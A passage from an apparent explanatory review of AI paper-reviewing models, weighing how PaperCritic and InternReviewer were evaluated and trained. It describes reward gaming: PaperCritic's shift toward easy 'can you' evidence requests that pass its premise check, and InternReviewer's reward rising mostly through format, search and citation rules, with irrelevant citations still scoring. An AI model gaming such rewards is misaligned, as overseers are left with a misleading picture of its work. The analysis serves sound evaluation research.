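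A small human study gives weaker support. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the reviews were equally good, at least five of the seven would prefer PaperCritic's 23% of the time. The experts also chose the five best objections from each pair of reviews, and 19 of the 35 were PaperCritic's. Random choices would have included about 18 of PaperCritic's, based on the average number of objections each model writes. Length may also have influenced the experts, since PaperCritic's reviews are typically about 40% longer and reviewers at NeurIPS gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text.

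Another weakness is that the papers are submissions to the ICLR conference from 2020 to 2023. The papers and their reviews are public, so any of the models may have been trained on them. A critic that learned from them may also judge papers by the comparisons and datasets that were standard at the time. Testing it on recent submissions would address both concerns.

### Does it see more or object more?

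After the researchers cut off each review at eight objections, PaperCritic averaged 7.98 per conference paper and the untrained model 8.00, so PaperCritic's improvement doesn't come from raising more objections. Its objections are longer, at about 156 tokens each compared with 105. Length is unlikely to explain the fourfold increase in precision, because although longer objections might match the list more easily, they also contain more premises that could be false.

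Ryu and colleagues then tested the critic on other material without further training:

| Material | Precision, untrained | Precision, PaperCritic | Recall, untrained | Recall, PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-family papers | 34.0 | 76.3 | 30.0 | 49.7 |
| Code changes | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 17.0 |
| Legal contracts | 13.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Stories | – | – | 78.0 | 90.0 |

The result on 50 Nature-family papers is the most convincing, because precision more than doubled as recall rose, which couldn't happen if PaperCritic had only raised more objections of the same quality. PaperCritic had learned only from machine-learning papers, so its skill seems to extend to other empirical research. But GPT-5.4 graded this test too, and the researchers didn't repeat it with another grader. PaperCritic's F1 of 58.7 can't be compared with the 50.5 that *On the limits and opportunities of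 AI reviewers* reports for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, because Ryu and colleagues changed the procedure and gave their models only the main paper.

On code, recall nearly doubled while precision hardly changed. If each correct objection matched one human comment, these averages would imply that PaperCritic raised roughly 1.8 times as many objections as the untrained model, and that recall rose mostly because it objected more. The number of objections per review would show whether this happened, but the researchers report it only for conference papers.

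The contracts suggest another possibility, that PaperCritic learned to repeat itself less. That would be useful, but different from learning to recognize errors it couldn't recognize before. The 100 contracts contain 298 planted conflicts with the law, about three each. If both models raised eight objections per contract, the untrained model made about 1.1 correct objections per contract but found only 0.45 distinct conflicts, so it must often have reported the same conflict more than once. PaperCritic made about 1.2 correct objections and found 1.1 distinct conflicts.

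The low precision on code also understates how often the critic was right. An objection that doesn't match a human reviewer's comment is scored as wrong, even if it is plausible. On Nature-family papers, the grader judges each objection directly, so the difference in scoring may explain part of the contrast between the two tests.

The story results are the weakest evidence of transfer. The score is the share of 100 deliberately damaged stories that received any feedback addressing the biggest problem, so a longer list of feedback has more chances to succeed. The test doesn't measure precision and includes no undamaged stories.

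Imitation alone made the model worse on code, contracts and stories. Its recall on code fell from 8.9% to 1.0% before reinforcement learning raised it to 17.0%. This resembles the earlier finding that skill at solving mathematics problems transfers better after reinforcement learning than after imitation. However, Ryu and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train a comparison model on a task unrelated to critique, so general practice at writing thorough lists could explain some of the gains.

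### Requests for evidence and mistaken equations

Reinforcement learning also changed PaperCritic's wording. The phrase "can you" appears in 71.9% of its objections, up from none after the imitation stage, and usually introduces a request for evidence. For a paper on removing hidden triggers from models, PaperCritic requested measurements showing that the artificial attacks used in the defense resembled the hidden trigger. This is real empirical critique, because the measurements would help show whether the method works for the reason the paper gives.

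Such requests are also safe under this reward, because every paper lacks countless pieces of evidence and a critic can easily find a request whose premise is true. Objections with "can you" passed the premise check 15.5 percentage points more often than the rest. Whether a request is worth making depends on how much the missing evidence matters, and the students agreed least on that judgment.

PaperCritic was less reliable on the material closest to mathematics. Its objections about inconsistent notation or equations passed the check on premises 25.1 points less often than its other objections. In one case, its proposed correction to an equation was identical to the original. Errors in converting the PDFs to text may have caused some of these objections, as they did for the models tested on SPOT.

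None of the five test sets is mathematical, so the results don't show whether training on papers helps or harms a model's ability to locate errors in mathematics. The poor objections to equations suggest that the two skills can develop separately, but they don't show how the untrained model would have done. Running both models on ProcessBench would be a simple way to find out.

### InternReviewer and its "objective" reward

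Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, avoid using models as judges because they consider such judges unstable. They asked a model judge three times whether their critic, InternReviewer, wrote better reviews than its untrained base model. InternReviewer won 60%, 50% and 35% of the comparisons. When they swapped the order of the reviews, it won 35%, 25% and 45%.

Their alternative, which they call an objective reward, adds up four parts:

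- **Similarity:** a learned model called POLAR-7B scores how closely the review resembles a human review of the same paper, giving between −2 and 2 points.
- **Format:** a review of the right length with all the required sections earns 1.5 points.
- **Search:** the critic earns 1 point for using its literature search tool about once or twice.
- **Citations:** the critic gains points if its citations match its reference list, and loses them if it cites a paper that the search didn't return.

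The last three parts are objective in that they follow fixed rules, but none of them tests whether an objection is correct. InternReviewer could falsely claim that the invented study trained only three models and still earn every point for format, search and citations.

The similarity score also depends on a learned model, and it uses one human review as the standard. A single review is a poor standard for judging individual objections because two reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, when each criticism from one human reviewer was paired with each criticism from another, about 3% of the pairs made the same point. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, but experts considered 82% of those correct.

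Similarity contributed little to the rise in InternReviewer's reward during training. Based on the published averages, the total reward rose from about 0.05 to 3.97, and only about 0.28 of that came from similarity. The rest came from following the rules on format, search and citations.

The critic did become much better at citing papers that exist, which is valuable because AI reviewers often invent references. But a real reference can still be irrelevant. In a sample review of a paper on faster reasoning, InternReviewer cited only one paper, on whether language models can plan, to support a claim that earlier research had overlooked a particular bottleneck. The citation passes the check because the search returned that paper.

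People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, but they preferred the untrained model's in 80%. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons per model. If so, the trained model won only one more comparison than the untrained one.

Ryu and colleagues tested rewards for similarity more directly. They trained copies of PaperCritic's base model by several other methods, including a reward for sharing words with the good criticisms on the list. None of these copies had an F1 above 23.7 on conference papers, compared with PaperCritic's 45.1. Word overlap is a cruder measure of similarity than POLAR-7B, and the test uses the criteria that PaperCritic was trained to meet. Still, the copy rewarded for word overlap raised almost exactly as many objections as PaperCritic, so the gap in F1 comes from which objections each model raised.
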